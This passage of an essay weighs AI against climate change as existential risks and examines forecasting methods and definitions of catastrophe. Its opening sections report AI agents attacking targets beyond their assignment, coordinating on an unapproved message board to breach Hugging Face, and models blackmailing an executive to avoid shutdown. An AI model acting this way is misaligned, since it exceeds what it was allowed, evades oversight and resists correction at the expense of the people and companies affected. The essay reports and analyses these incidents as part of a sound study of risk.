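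The agents in the July attack used another company's computers as a step towards their goal, much as the third premise predicts. The Next Web reports a similar finding in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release, in a full simulation and without OpenAI's cyber safeguards. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model.

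Evidence that AI systems resist correction is more limited. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to shut them down. The researchers designed the scenario to leave the models few alternatives, so the result shows that models can behave this way but gives little indication of how often they would.

The usual objection to the fourth premise is that people would have many chances to notice trouble and step in, which Swoboda and colleagues call the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. The reply is that a system that plans better than people could foresee their moves. Companies racing each other also have reasons not to stop and look. In July several checkpoints failed. According to METR's investigation, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved,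 and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that it discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in four days earlier.

But OpenAI contained the agents and later paused some of its training for two weeks. Reuters (September 2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company then dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. People regained control after it failed, but these systems were not good enough at hiding. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest comparing how fast capability and control grow. They admit that nobody has a common unit for the two, and that a widening gap might still leave a safe margin.

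Developers also assess the dangers of their own models. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. These ratings mostly concern what people could do with a model, so they support the first premise and the worry about misuse but have little to do with whether a model has goals of its own.

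Sceptics suspect that the companies welcome such announcements. El Louadi calls talk of existential risk a distraction from surveillance and from the concentration of computing power in a few firms. Swoboda and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that this talk caused the rise in investment, which the success of ChatGPT explains more simply. They add that more money could pay for work on both present and future harms. Swoboda and colleagues are right about the evidence, but El Louadi could still be right that companies would rather discuss a future superintelligence than their market share. That preference wouldn't make any of the four premises false.

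The last step, from losing control to extinction, is the weakest. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, without any real say over the future. They argue that extinction needs its own argument, because people are scattered across the world and some can adapt to almost anything. The strength of the case therefore depends on the definition of "existential risk". Swoboda and colleagues use the term to mean extinction, which leaves a large gap at the end of the argument. On Bostrom's or Ord's definition, permanent disempowerment would also count as an existential catastrophe.

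### Where climate stands

Climate change ranks much lower in this scheme. Bostrom put runaway warming last in his 2002 list of sudden extinctions, and hoped that technology could counteract it in time. He left biodiversity loss off that list because he thought it too unlikely to kill everyone. He included ecological destruction among his "crunches", because a civilisation that had collapsed for some other reason might not be able to rebuild on a ruined planet.

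To cause extinction, a disaster has to reach people in every environment where they live and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. Global warming will bring drought, flood, famine and disease, and could kill a very large number of people, but researchers have not found a direct path from there to extinction. They mostly say the same about natural pandemics and nuclear war. Ord knows of no scientific account of how a war with today's nuclear arsenals would lead to extinction, even though he thinks nuclear risk has gone up.

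He thinks climate risk has gone down. He breaks the question into how much carbon people will emit, how much warming that carbon will cause, and how much damage the warming will do. People have lowered the first part of the risk by acting, and the world is no longer following the worst of the standard emissions scenarios, on which many of the direst predictions were based. The second part turned out to be smaller than previously thought. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) used to put the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 4.5 degrees, with about a one-in-six chance of something higher. Its likely range is now 2.5 to 4 degrees, with a 95 per cent chance that the figure is below 5.

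Ord reports no such progress on the third question, how much damage a given amount of warming does. When a commenter on *The Precipice Revisited* challenged his optimism, he conceded that "mixed" might be a better summary for climate, partly because of a long run of exceptional heat. One model suggests that if carbon dioxide reached about three times its present level, a common type of low cloud could break up and add about 8 degrees of warming, though the modellers stress how uncertain this is. In 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues, several of them climate scientists, called the worst cases "dangerously unexplored", which is a fair criticism of a field whose researchers pride themselves on thinking about worst cases.

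Researchers take climate change seriously as something that makes other disasters more likely. Ord calls these risk factors, and his main example is war between great powers, which might add more to existential risk than all natural hazards combined. Failed harvests and mass migration could make such a war more likely, and governments busy with them would have less attention for AI. A researcher can therefore rank climate change low as a direct threat and still think it matters a great deal for survival.

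The low ranking also reflects how effective altruists choose causes. They ask how important, tractable and neglected a problem is. According to Beard and Torres, many of them favour AI safety because far fewer people work on it than on climate change or nuclear security, and not necessarily because they think AI is the most likely cause of catastrophe. A climate campaigner who sees AI at the top of such a list could easily mistake the list for a ranking of dangers.

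### From single hazards to whole systems

Beard and Torres call the field's original method "etiological", meaning that researchers sorted disasters by cause. Researchers would trace a causal chain, for example from nuclear war to burning cities, soot in the upper atmosphere and famine, and then look for a link they could break. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković arranged their collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) by cause, under risks from nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts. The method works when there are few chains and each is simple.

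It also gave people a reason to neglect what happens after a catastrophe is triggered. Scientists who warned of nuclear war and other man-made disasters often opposed civil defence, famine relief or geoengineering, partly because they feared that these measures would fail or make governments careless. Stengers would recognise the worry about geoengineering.

In 2014 the risk researcher Seth Baum and the Earth-system modeller Itsuki Handoh tried to combine existential risk with the planetary boundaries. They proposed a framework for assessing how much change in the Earth's systems a society could absorb, and how the chance of irreversible human loss grows as the change continues. Counting the seven breached boundaries doesn't answer either question. Beard and Torres consider the framework important but underdeveloped, and say researchers have applied it only informally.

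In 2018, Shahar Avin and colleagues at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk described a global catastrophe as a combination of damage to a system that people depend on, a way for the damage to spread worldwide, and a failure to prevent or contain it. A regional famine, however terrible, doesn't threaten humanity unless something spreads its effects worldwide. The same year, Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, who studied disaster law in Copenhagen, borrowed a distinction between hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures. If a supervolcano erupts, the eruption is the hazard, the dimmed sunlight is the exposure, and the vulnerability is that the world's farms would fail together. They noted that small shocks have brought down fragile societies, so a disaster could end civilisation without any single cause big enough to look existential. They also warned that removing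 the best-known hazards might make people feel safe when they weren't.

AI research broadened in the same period. Alongside the fear of a superintelligence, researchers studied malicious use and the effects of increasingly powerful systems on institutions, including harms that build up slowly. But the older focus on hazards persists. When Bostrom classified civilisation's vulnerabilities in 2019, he named each type after an imagined technology or disaster, such as "easy nukes" or "worse global warming", and Beard and Torres object that he was still thinking about hazards. The four-premise argument about AI also takes this older approach, since it traces a single chain of events from one cause.

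## Can an unprecedented catastrophe be given a probability?

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. Most of that came from AI that doesn't share human goals, which he put at one in ten, while he gave climate change only about one in a thousand. Latour and Stengers offered no such figure for any of the disasters they wrote about.

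Human extinction has never happened, so there are no earlier cases to count, and nobody would be left afterwards to check a forecast. Rowe and Beard, in *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, recall Carl Sagan's remark that a theory about the end of the world can be tested by experiment at most once.

Ord explained in an interview that he sees about an even chance that people will build something more intelligent than humanity this century, and about a one-in-five chance that they would then lose control of their future. Multiplying the two gives his figure of one in ten for AI. He assumed that people would respond to the danger as it grew, and he says the figure would have been considerably higher otherwise.

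Ord also warns that each figure could be three times too high or too low. This gives a range of about 3 to 30 per cent for AI and about 0.03 to 0.3 per cent for climate change. The ranges don't overlap, so errors of that size wouldn't change his ranking. But his errors may be larger. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a commentary on an effective altruist forum, suggests that the real risk could be lower by several factors of ten. It also describes Ord's estimate as unclear about which kinds of AI failure it includes, such as a system that faithfully carried out a dictator's orders.

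### The case for numbers

In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the report, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind. Their answers ran from 20 to 80 per cent, although they had all agreed on the wording. Two people who both call AI a real danger to humanity may likewise be thinking of 30 per cent and 0.3 per cent, and would only discover the disagreement by giving figures.

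Anyone who faces three dangers and can fund only one project has to compare the dangers, even if only implicitly. Bostrom made such a comparison when he ranked existential dangers in 2002. He gave no probability for any single danger, but he wrote that it would be misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent.

People can also revise a numerical estimate in a way that others can see. At a 2008 conference in Oxford, researchers answered an informal survey about human extinction before 2100. Their median estimate for all causes together was 19 per cent, with 5 per cent each for superintelligent AI and for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology. Ord's 2020 list had no separate entry for nanotechnology. The technology had advanced more slowly than its enthusiasts expected, which is a reasonable ground for lowering the estimate but also raises the question of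 what the original 5 per cent was based on.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The organisers brought together experts on the various dangers and "superforecasters", people who had been unusually good at predicting events over short periods, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 89 experts and 80 superforecasters took part.

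The participants made forecasts first alone, then in teams drawn from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading what another team had written. The organisers could reward accuracy directly on questions that would be settled within a few years. They couldn't do this for extinction by 2100, so they rewarded people for predicting what the other forecasters would say and for writing arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

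The table gives the median estimates alongside figures from the 2008 survey and from Ord. In the tournament columns, "experts" are specialists in the danger being estimated. Ord's figures cover any existential catastrophe over a hundred years, and the others cover extinction by 2100.

| Cause | 2008 survey | Ord, 2020 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Experts, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
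| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| All causes | 19% | 17% | 1% | 6% |

According to Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament*, the organisers hoped that experts, who knew the subjects, and superforecasters, who knew how to forecast, would reach similar estimates if they had money at stake and months to talk. Their estimates still differed by a factor of eight on AI and a factor of a hundred on engineered pandemics.

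The institute then tried again with 22 people picked because they disagreed about AI. The worried ones put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. For weeks they looked for events in the next few years that would change their minds. They found some, but even the best would have closed only a small part of the gap. The numbers were useful because everybody could see exactly how far apart they were, but the exercise also shows that putting a number on a disagreement needn't help people settle it.

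AI researchers as a profession are more worried than the superforecasters. Katja Grace and colleagues published a survey of 2,778 of them in 2024. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to extinction or something equally bad. The median was 5 per cent in a group asked about AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment by any route, but 10 per cent in a group asked only about this happening because people couldn't control the systems. These medians are inconsistent, because the first outcome includes the second and so must be at least as likely.

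The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures concern the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), not extinction. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

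### Forecasts that came due

Some of the questions from 2022 now have answers. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a reference page with a machine-written summary, reports that superforecasters had given the AI progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. The questions included scores on mathematics and general-knowledge tests, and whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Two systems did so in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent.

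*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating AI progress.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The experts were less wrong and also worried more about extinction, but their better forecasts of progress don't show that they were right about extinction. The superforecasters already thought there was roughly a 75 per cent chance of AGI by 2100. If they had been certain of it, their estimate of extinction from AI would have risen from 0.38 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, still far below the experts' 3 per cent. So most of the disagreement must be about what happens once such systems exist, which AI results on mathematics tests can't settle.

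Faster progress leaves people less time to make the systems safe, so a forecaster who was surprised by the Olympiad should probably worry a bit more, though they can't work out how much more from a benchmark. A forecaster who predicted every score correctly could still be badly wrong about whether companies will notice a dangerous system in time to stop it.

### What a probability rests on

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor grant that proof of an existential risk might come too late to be useful. But governments have to choose which possible dangers to prepare for, and they spend little on preparing for an alien invasion. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore ask where a usable probability could come from.

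An insurer estimates the chance of a car crash from past crashes, which statisticians call a reference class. Extinction by AI has no reference class, and people can get whatever answer they prefer by choosing whether to compare it with other species that humans drove out or with earlier inventions. Astronomers can use physics to help estimate the danger from asteroids, but nobody has a comparable theory of what advanced AI will do. This leaves judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates made this way little better than guesses and call the process "pseudo-quantification".

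A probability can measure how strongly someone believes something, so people can assign one even to a unique event. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* covers several ways to improve beliefs about such events, including structured interviews with experts and diagrams that trace how a chain of failures could lead to disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not treat Ord's one-in-ten estimate as evidence, even if it reflects what he believes.

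A good record on other questions is limited evidence that a forecaster can judge the probability of human extinction. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of a series of unlikely disasters. Even if the true chance were zero, it would take about 300 separate cases without a disaster before anyone could say with 95 per cent confidence that 1 per cent was too high, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. Human extinction can happen only once, so it offers no such series. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions such as elections, where confusing 1 per cent with 0.01 per cent hardly affects a forecaster's score.

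titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, grants that the estimates aren't completely made up. Researchers often know a great deal about parts of a danger, but this knowledge settles much less than it seems to. The blogger's test case is terrorism, for which researchers had a list of more than 13,000 attacks. Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard used such a list to estimate how likely it had been that one attack would be as deadly as that of 11 September 2001. Their answers ranged from 11 to 35 per cent, depending on the curve they fitted to the largest attacks. With thousands of cases, they could only get within a factor of three.

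Ord himself had raised a related problem twelve years before *The Precipice*. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a tiny probability is really giving the probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If X is the disaster and A stands for "the argument is sound", then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

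Suppose a physicist calculates that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth. Perhaps one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and perhaps the chance of disaster in those cases is one in a thousand. The possibility of a mistake then adds a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, a thousand times the physicist's figure, so it accounts for almost all the danger.

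This is a good reason to distrust very small probabilities, including any for climate change or AI, and it also counts against very large ones. Someone whose argument implies a 90 per cent chance of doom should lower that figure to allow for a mistake in the argument. Doubting an argument tends to move an estimate towards what one would have believed without the argument, and people disagree about what that is for AI.

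Someone has to list the possible outcomes before anyone can assign them probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (2025) treats the lack of such a list as the main obstacle for frontier AI, the most advanced systems. Analysts tend to expect the future to resemble the worst thing they have seen, a habit named after the Roman poet Lucretius. The paper proposes that some people write and refine disaster scenarios while others estimate the likelihood and the damage, as insurers do when they price a policy. This should help with dangers that somebody can imagine when asked, but insurers still couldn't price a scenario that nobody had written.

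In *Calamity Theory* (2021), the literary scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods say they think existential-risk writers aren't really calculating probabilities. Their first chapter, *Endgame Philosophy*, previews the next, "Probability and Speculation", which describes a "rhetoric of probability" in which talk of likelihood encourages writers to imagine dreadful or wonderful futures, though they never do the calculations. Their example is Bostrom's 2002 list, which ranks risks without giving figures. Writing soon after the outbreak of Covid-19, Schuster and Woods also found it curious that natural pandemics and extreme warming were near the bottom of the list.

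They are right about the 2002 list. Their point about the ranking of pandemics is weaker, because Bostrom ranked pandemics only by the chance that they would end humanity, and Covid-19 came nowhere near doing so. Since 2008, researchers in this field have also produced many figures. These are open to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that they rest on judgement, but anyone who gives a figure such as 0.38 per cent at least commits to a specific estimate.

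### Climate change and AI as large worlds

Peter Katzenstein, who studies international relations at Cornell, is one of the few writers to discuss global warming and AI together. In *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he distinguishes a "small" world, where people can calculate risks, from a "large" one, where they can't say what might happen. He thinks global warming and AI both belong partly to the large world, and that people who treat them as small-world problems give themselves a false sense of control.

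On AI, he argues that nobody can predict inventions, because anyone who could describe a future invention well enough could already start building it. That is a reason to doubt detailed predictions, but engineers correctly expected solar cells to keep getting cheaper without knowing how manufacturers would do it. The length of the tasks that AI models can complete has also followed a fairly regular trend for several years.

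Katzenstein reports that ocean acidity has risen by 26 per cent since before the industrial revolution and that scientists expect it to rise by 170 per cent by 2100. He says the cost might be hundreds of billions of dollars a year, or much more or less, and that nobody knows. The phrase covers acidification, which chemists understand well, its cost, which economists don't, and conscious machines, about which people know far less than about either. But Katzenstein warns against drawing the line between his two worlds too sharply. After the Los Angeles fires in January 2025, for example, insurers had to put a price on houses there without knowing how far the past was still a guide.

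Geoff Mann, a geographer, makes a related complaint about climate research in the London Review of Books (2023). He says climate scientists deal with uncertainty constantly, but they do it using probability. He asks people to take stock of what they can't know instead of trying to "fabricate precision out of desperation".

### Calibrated language

Climate scientists, unlike Latour and Stengers, use probabilities, and the IPCC has an official vocabulary for them. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 per cent, and "virtually certain" at least 99 per cent.

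The authors also state their confidence, from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is, how good it is, and how far it agrees. The panel's guidance is to give a probability only where the evidence is strong enough to support one, and otherwise to describe the evidence and the authors' confidence in it. For example, they rate warming of 2.5 to 4 degrees for a doubling of carbon dioxide as "likely", with high confidence.

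Climate scientists sometimes don't give a probability for an extreme outcome. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projects that sea level will likely rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 if emissions are very high. It adds that it can't rule out a rise of nearly 2 metres, because scientists don't understand well enough how ice sheets break up. The panel calls this deep uncertainty and doesn't give a probability for the higher figure.

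The panel gives no odds on its emissions scenarios either. When it published a new set in 2000, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider complained that politicians, who knew less than the authors, would now guess the odds themselves. Two of the authors replied that emissions depend on choices people haven't made yet, and that nobody can measure the likelihood of those choices as they can for a physical process. Katzenstein quotes a similar remark by the climate scientist Kate Marvel, who says she knows which laws every air molecule must obey but that there is no equivalent for human beings.

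Like emissions, the risk of an AI catastrophe depends heavily on what companies and governments decide. It also depends on how future systems will behave, and engineers have no way of predicting that as reliable as the physics of carbon dioxide. By the IPCC's standards, an estimate of one in ten would probably not be given as a probability. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the dominant approach to existential risk lags behind climate science and disaster research in this respect. They object that its followers rely on expected values and compare dangers for which the evidence differs greatly in quantity and quality.

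Rowe and Beard propose that researchers attach a measure of confidence to each probability. Ord's readers might then see "one in ten" for AI marked "very low confidence", next to "one in a million" for asteroids marked "high confidence". They would know much better how far to trust each number, but a finance minister would still have to decide how much weight to give a low-confidence estimate of one in ten.

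### Fat tails

William Nordhaus of Yale won a Nobel prize in 2018 for models that weigh the costs of climate change against the costs of preventing it. Martin Weitzman of Harvard, who had also worked on the problem for years, worried about how such models handle unlikely extremes.

Both columns of the example below start from the IPCC's older estimate that a doubling of carbon dioxide has a one-in-six chance of causing more than 4.5 degrees of warming. In the thin-tailed column, the chance of more extreme warming falls as it does on a bell curve centred on 3 degrees. In the fat-tailed column it falls more slowly, dropping to one-eighth each time the warming doubles.

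| Warming | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4.5 degrees | 16% | 16% |
| Above 6 degrees | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| Above 9 degrees | 0.003% | 2% |

Suppose that warming below 9 degrees costs 5 units on average, and that anything above it costs 1,000. With the thin tail, the extreme adds 0.03 to the expected cost, and an economist can safely ignore it. With the fat tail, it adds 20, four times as much as everything else together. Katzenstein quotes Weitzman on this point: "It's not the median values that are gonna kill us." But the two curves look nearly the same in the middle, where most of the data are.

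Weitzman generalised the argument in 2009 in what he called the dismal theorem. Scientists have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data, and uncertainty about the spread makes extreme outcomes more probable. If the loss also grows without limit as consumption falls towards zero, the expected loss is infinite. To get a finite answer, an economist has to cap the loss from the end of civilisation, and the result depends on the cap. Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs special assumptions, under which people would pay almost anything to avoid a minute chance of ruin. His objection resembles the complaint about Pascal's mugging.

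The IPCC's newer range implies a thinner tail than the one in this example. Weitzman knew that his reasoning applied to other dangers, including asteroids, pandemics and runaway computer systems. He thought climate change was more serious but admitted that this was mostly intuition. For AI, nobody has data on either the middle of the curve or its tail.

### Dupuy's enlightened doomsaying

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy offers a way to take catastrophe seriously without requiring a probability or Stengers's trust in collective inquiry. He published *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* ("For an enlightened doomsaying") in 2002, the same year as Bostrom's paper, and two years later co-wrote a report on the ethics of nanotechnology for the French government.

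Dupuy thinks people fail to prevent disasters because they don't believe what they know. He cites the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before August 1914 he had thought a war with Germany both probable and impossible. When it came, it seemed perfectly natural to him. If Dupuy is right, people told that a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance, or even a 90 per cent chance, may still think it impossible, as Bergson did.

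People usually picture the future as a branching tree, in which their choices decide which branch becomes real. A disaster they prevent lies on a branch they never took, so it never seems quite real. Dupuy asks them to imagine a single future, as fixed as the past, and to decide what to do by looking back from it. His model is postwar French economic planning. The planners published a picture of the coming years that was attractive and believable enough that firms would act on it and so bring it about. Dupuy wants a picture that is believable but so repellent that people act to prevent that future.

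If people succeed in preventing the catastrophe, it was never the fixed future, and they were responding to something that was never going to happen. Dupuy discusses the biblical prophet Jonah, whom God sends to announce the destruction of Nineveh. The people repent, God spares the city, and Jonah is angry because events have made him a false prophet. A forecaster who warns of a disaster and helps to avert it is in the same position. The prophecy may also stop frightening people if they know in advance that it is meant to fail.

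Dupuy answers with the idea of an accident. The catastrophe remains part of the future, but with a small and indeterminate chance that it won't occur. He supports this with nuclear deterrence, which he thinks has worked because of the near misses. A threat that could never be carried out would frighten nobody, so peace has depended on the constant possibility that the bombs would go off by mistake.

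This looks very much like a probability that Dupuy declines to write down. He would object that a probability invites people to bet on one outcome, whereas he wants them to keep both in view. That may be a useful state of mind, and it suits nuclear weapons, which everybody knows exist and work. But people who regard disaster as fated may give up, as Pinker feared, and Dupuy gives no reason to expect that they will act instead.

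Dupuy's method also works on one catastrophe at a time. Someone could look back from a planet ruined by warming or from one where people had lost control to machines, and the two futures might call for opposite policies on, say, building power stations for data centres. Dupuy doesn't say how to choose between them, and it is hard to see how anyone could without asking which future is more likely.

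## Human extinction or the loss of particular worlds

Estimating the odds of a catastrophe requires deciding what counts as one. Existential-risk researchers look at the fate of humanity as a whole. Latour, Stengers and many writers close to them care more about particular worlds, meaning the land, language and way of life that one people can lose while everyone else carries on.

### Genocide and the 2002 definition

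In Bostrom's 2002 scheme, genocide isn't an existential risk because it is terminal but not global. His example was the destruction of several Native American nations. World wars and epidemics don't qualify either, because humanity could recover from them.

Bostrom argued that people were badly prepared for existential risks because they had learned to cope with predators, earthquakes, plagues and wars by trial and error, which was possible because somebody always survived to do better next time. He granted that these disasters were tragic for those immediately affected, but wrote that for humankind as a whole even the worst were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because they hadn't much changed the total of human suffering or happiness, or the long-term fate of the species. Beard and Torres took the title of their history from this remark.

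At the start of *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods call the passage callous. They also think its threshold is too high to be useful, because it excludes every catastrophe on record and, they say, an event that met it would leave nobody to confirm it. The claim that nobody would be left is slightly overstated, since Bostrom's definition also covers permanent damage that people survive, such as a dictatorship that never ends. But slavery, the conquest of the Americas and the Holocaust all fall below the threshold.

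Schuster and Woods also argue that genocide should meet Bostrom's definition of existential risk, because people who commit it want to permanently replace some ways of being human with others. They cite Hannah Arendt, who thought that totalitarian movements aimed to transform human nature and called the concentration camps their laboratories. If such a movement succeeded, it would permanently reduce what humanity could become, which is close to Bostrom's wording.

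Whether the reduction would be "drastic" depends on how one measures humanity's potential, and Bostrom's definition does not specify a measure. Bostrom thinks mostly of technology and the number of future lives, and by that measure the loss of a people of ten thousand is negligible. Someone who counts languages, laws and kinds of knowledge would get a different result. The activist Winona LaDuke, quoted by Schuster and Woods, says that over 2,000 Indigenous nations in the western hemisphere have gone extinct.

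In 2013 Bostrom published a graph of world population since 1900 and remarked that the Spanish flu, two world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register" on it. At most, he said, a reader who stared hard might see growth slow for a while. Schuster and Woods don't accuse him of denying that people suffered, but they object that he reduces "humanity" to a point on a curve and uses the curve to make his own choice of threshold look like a finding.

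The criticism of Bostrom's graph is right, because a population total can't show who is missing when births in one place offset killings in another. A graph of the Jewish population alone would show a collapse from about 16.6 million in 1939 that has still not been reversed more than eighty years later. Bostrom's graph also starts in 1900, long after the conquest of the Americas.

### Counting papers

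Bostrom has often complained that scholars neglect human extinction. In 2013 he reported that Scopus, a database of academic papers, listed 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. Schuster and Woods repeated the search in March 2020 and also tried JSTOR, which mainly covers the humanities and social sciences.

| Search term | Scopus | JSTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 100 | 66,809 |
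| Dung beetles | 2,103 | not given |
| Genocide | 7,166 | 43,926 |
| Extinction | 138,280 | 134,089 |

They conclude that Bostrom overlooks a huge amount of relevant work because he is too attached to his own terms. Yet the Scopus figures support his complaint, since papers on dung beetles outnumbered those on human extinction by at least 18 to 1 in 2013 and by 21 to 1 in 2020. The 7,166 papers show that scholars haven't neglected genocide, but a historian of Rwanda seldom has reason to ask how humanity might go extinct.

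JSTOR, by contrast, returned more results for human extinction than for genocide. These figures are hard to believe, because half of all the papers that mention extinction supposedly concern human extinction. The search probably returned anything that contained both words, including papers about people hunting animals to extinction. "Existential risk" returned only a little over a hundred results in either database. Counting papers also can't show which subject deserves more of them.

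Schuster and Woods do better when they reverse the question and ask why existential-risk researchers use so little genocide research. Historians of genocide know a good deal about how officials persuade ordinary people to take part in mass killing and which institutions have stopped them. Researchers who worry about a future regime with far more powerful weapons could use that knowledge.

### Peoples whose world has already ended

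Kyle Powys Whyte, a Potawatomi scholar of environmental justice, writes that Indigenous peoples have already endured what many other people dread most about the climate crisis. In the passage Schuster and Woods quote, he lists ecosystem collapse, species loss, economic crashes, forced relocation and cultural disintegration. In the 1830s, for example, the United States government drove many Potawatomi from the Great Lakes to the plains of Kansas, where much of what they knew about plants, animals and seasons no longer applied. Whyte says that many Indigenous people already see themselves as living after an apocalypse.

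Schuster and Woods use Whyte's argument against Bostrom's claim that humans have been able to cause an existential catastrophe only since 1945. The two claims are compatible, because colonists destroyed many peoples before 1945 but nobody could have killed everyone then. But Whyte's argument does count against presenting climate disaster as something no human society has been through.

The Brazilian philosopher Déborah Danowski and the anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro develop the same thought at length in *The Ends of the World* (2017), where they write that the present crisis hits "above all" peoples who did nothing to cause it. In the Portuguese original, *Há mundo por vir?* (2014), they state that the world ended five centuries ago for the native peoples of the Americas, and date the first sign of that end to 12 October 1492. Over the next century and a half, disease, war and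 forced labour may have killed up to 95 per cent of the population. They report that some demographers put the loss at a fifth of humanity.

That figure is at the top of the range. Roughly 50 million deaths by 1610, the estimate behind one proposed start date for the Anthropocene, would be about a tenth of the roughly 500 million people then alive. The same share today would be more than 800 million people. On Bostrom's scheme, the deaths by 1610 would still count as endurable, and in one sense they were, because humanity survived.

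Danowski and Viveiros de Castro are most interested in the Indigenous survivors of invasion, whom they describe as people without a world, refugees in a place that now belonged to their invaders. Yet the United Nations counted some 370 million Indigenous people in 70 countries, more than the combined population of the United States and Canada when the book came out. The Maya lived through the collapse of their great cities, then the conquest, then the division of their land among several states. Their population is growing, and some of them joined the Zapatista uprising in southern Mexico and still govern themselves. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro consider the Maya experts in the end of the world who could teach others how to live after it.

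Latour doubted whether Indigenous peoples could scale up their way of life to suit giant cities. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro answer that city dwellers may soon have to live on a smaller scale, in which case simple tools and small populations would be an advantage. An existential-risk researcher might agree, since isolated groups who can feed themselves might well be the ones to survive a global collapse.

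But some peoples do not survive the end of their world. *Is There Any World to Come?* (Danowski and Viveiros de Castro 2015), an English extract from the book, appears alongside an eighteenth-century drawing of two masked members of the Jurupixuna, an Amazonian people who no longer exist. The Maya can teach others how to live after a catastrophe, but no Jurupixuna are left to do so. Bostrom draws the same distinction between survival and extinction for the whole human species.

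In *Counter-apocalyptic beginnings*, Savransky treats apocalypse as the end of some world within this one. He objects to stories about the Anthropocene that mistake the end of Euro-American extractive living for the end of everything. This is a fair warning about climate politics, where a rich country's discomfort can pass for the end of the world, but it doesn't apply to a disaster that leaves nobody alive.

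### The Singularity as an end of the world

Danowski and Viveiros de Castro sort stories about the end of the world by what disappears. In some, people vanish and leave "a world without us", and extinction belongs in this group. In others, the world vanishes and leaves "us without world", and this is where they put the Singularity.

The computer scientist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted the Singularity, a moment when machines overtake human intelligence and progress becomes too fast to follow. In Kurzweil's version, people merge with the machines, copy their minds onto other hardware and no longer have to die. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro call this a cybernetic Rapture, after the belief that Christ will lift the faithful to heaven. They think believers in the Singularity hope to do without the world by making everything human, and they suggest that "human" here may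 mean Californian. They also point out that Kurzweil's followers seldom ask whether the climate will hold out long enough for the Singularity to happen.

Danowski and Viveiros de Castro compare this with Amazonian myths, which run in the opposite direction. In a Yawanawa myth, people existed before anything else. The Aikewara say the same but make an exception for tortoises. Some of these first people turned into animals, plants, rivers and stars, and those who didn't change became today's human beings. Amazonian rituals, they explain, are meant to keep those transformations stable, whereas believers in the Singularity want to speed up the change from animals into machines.

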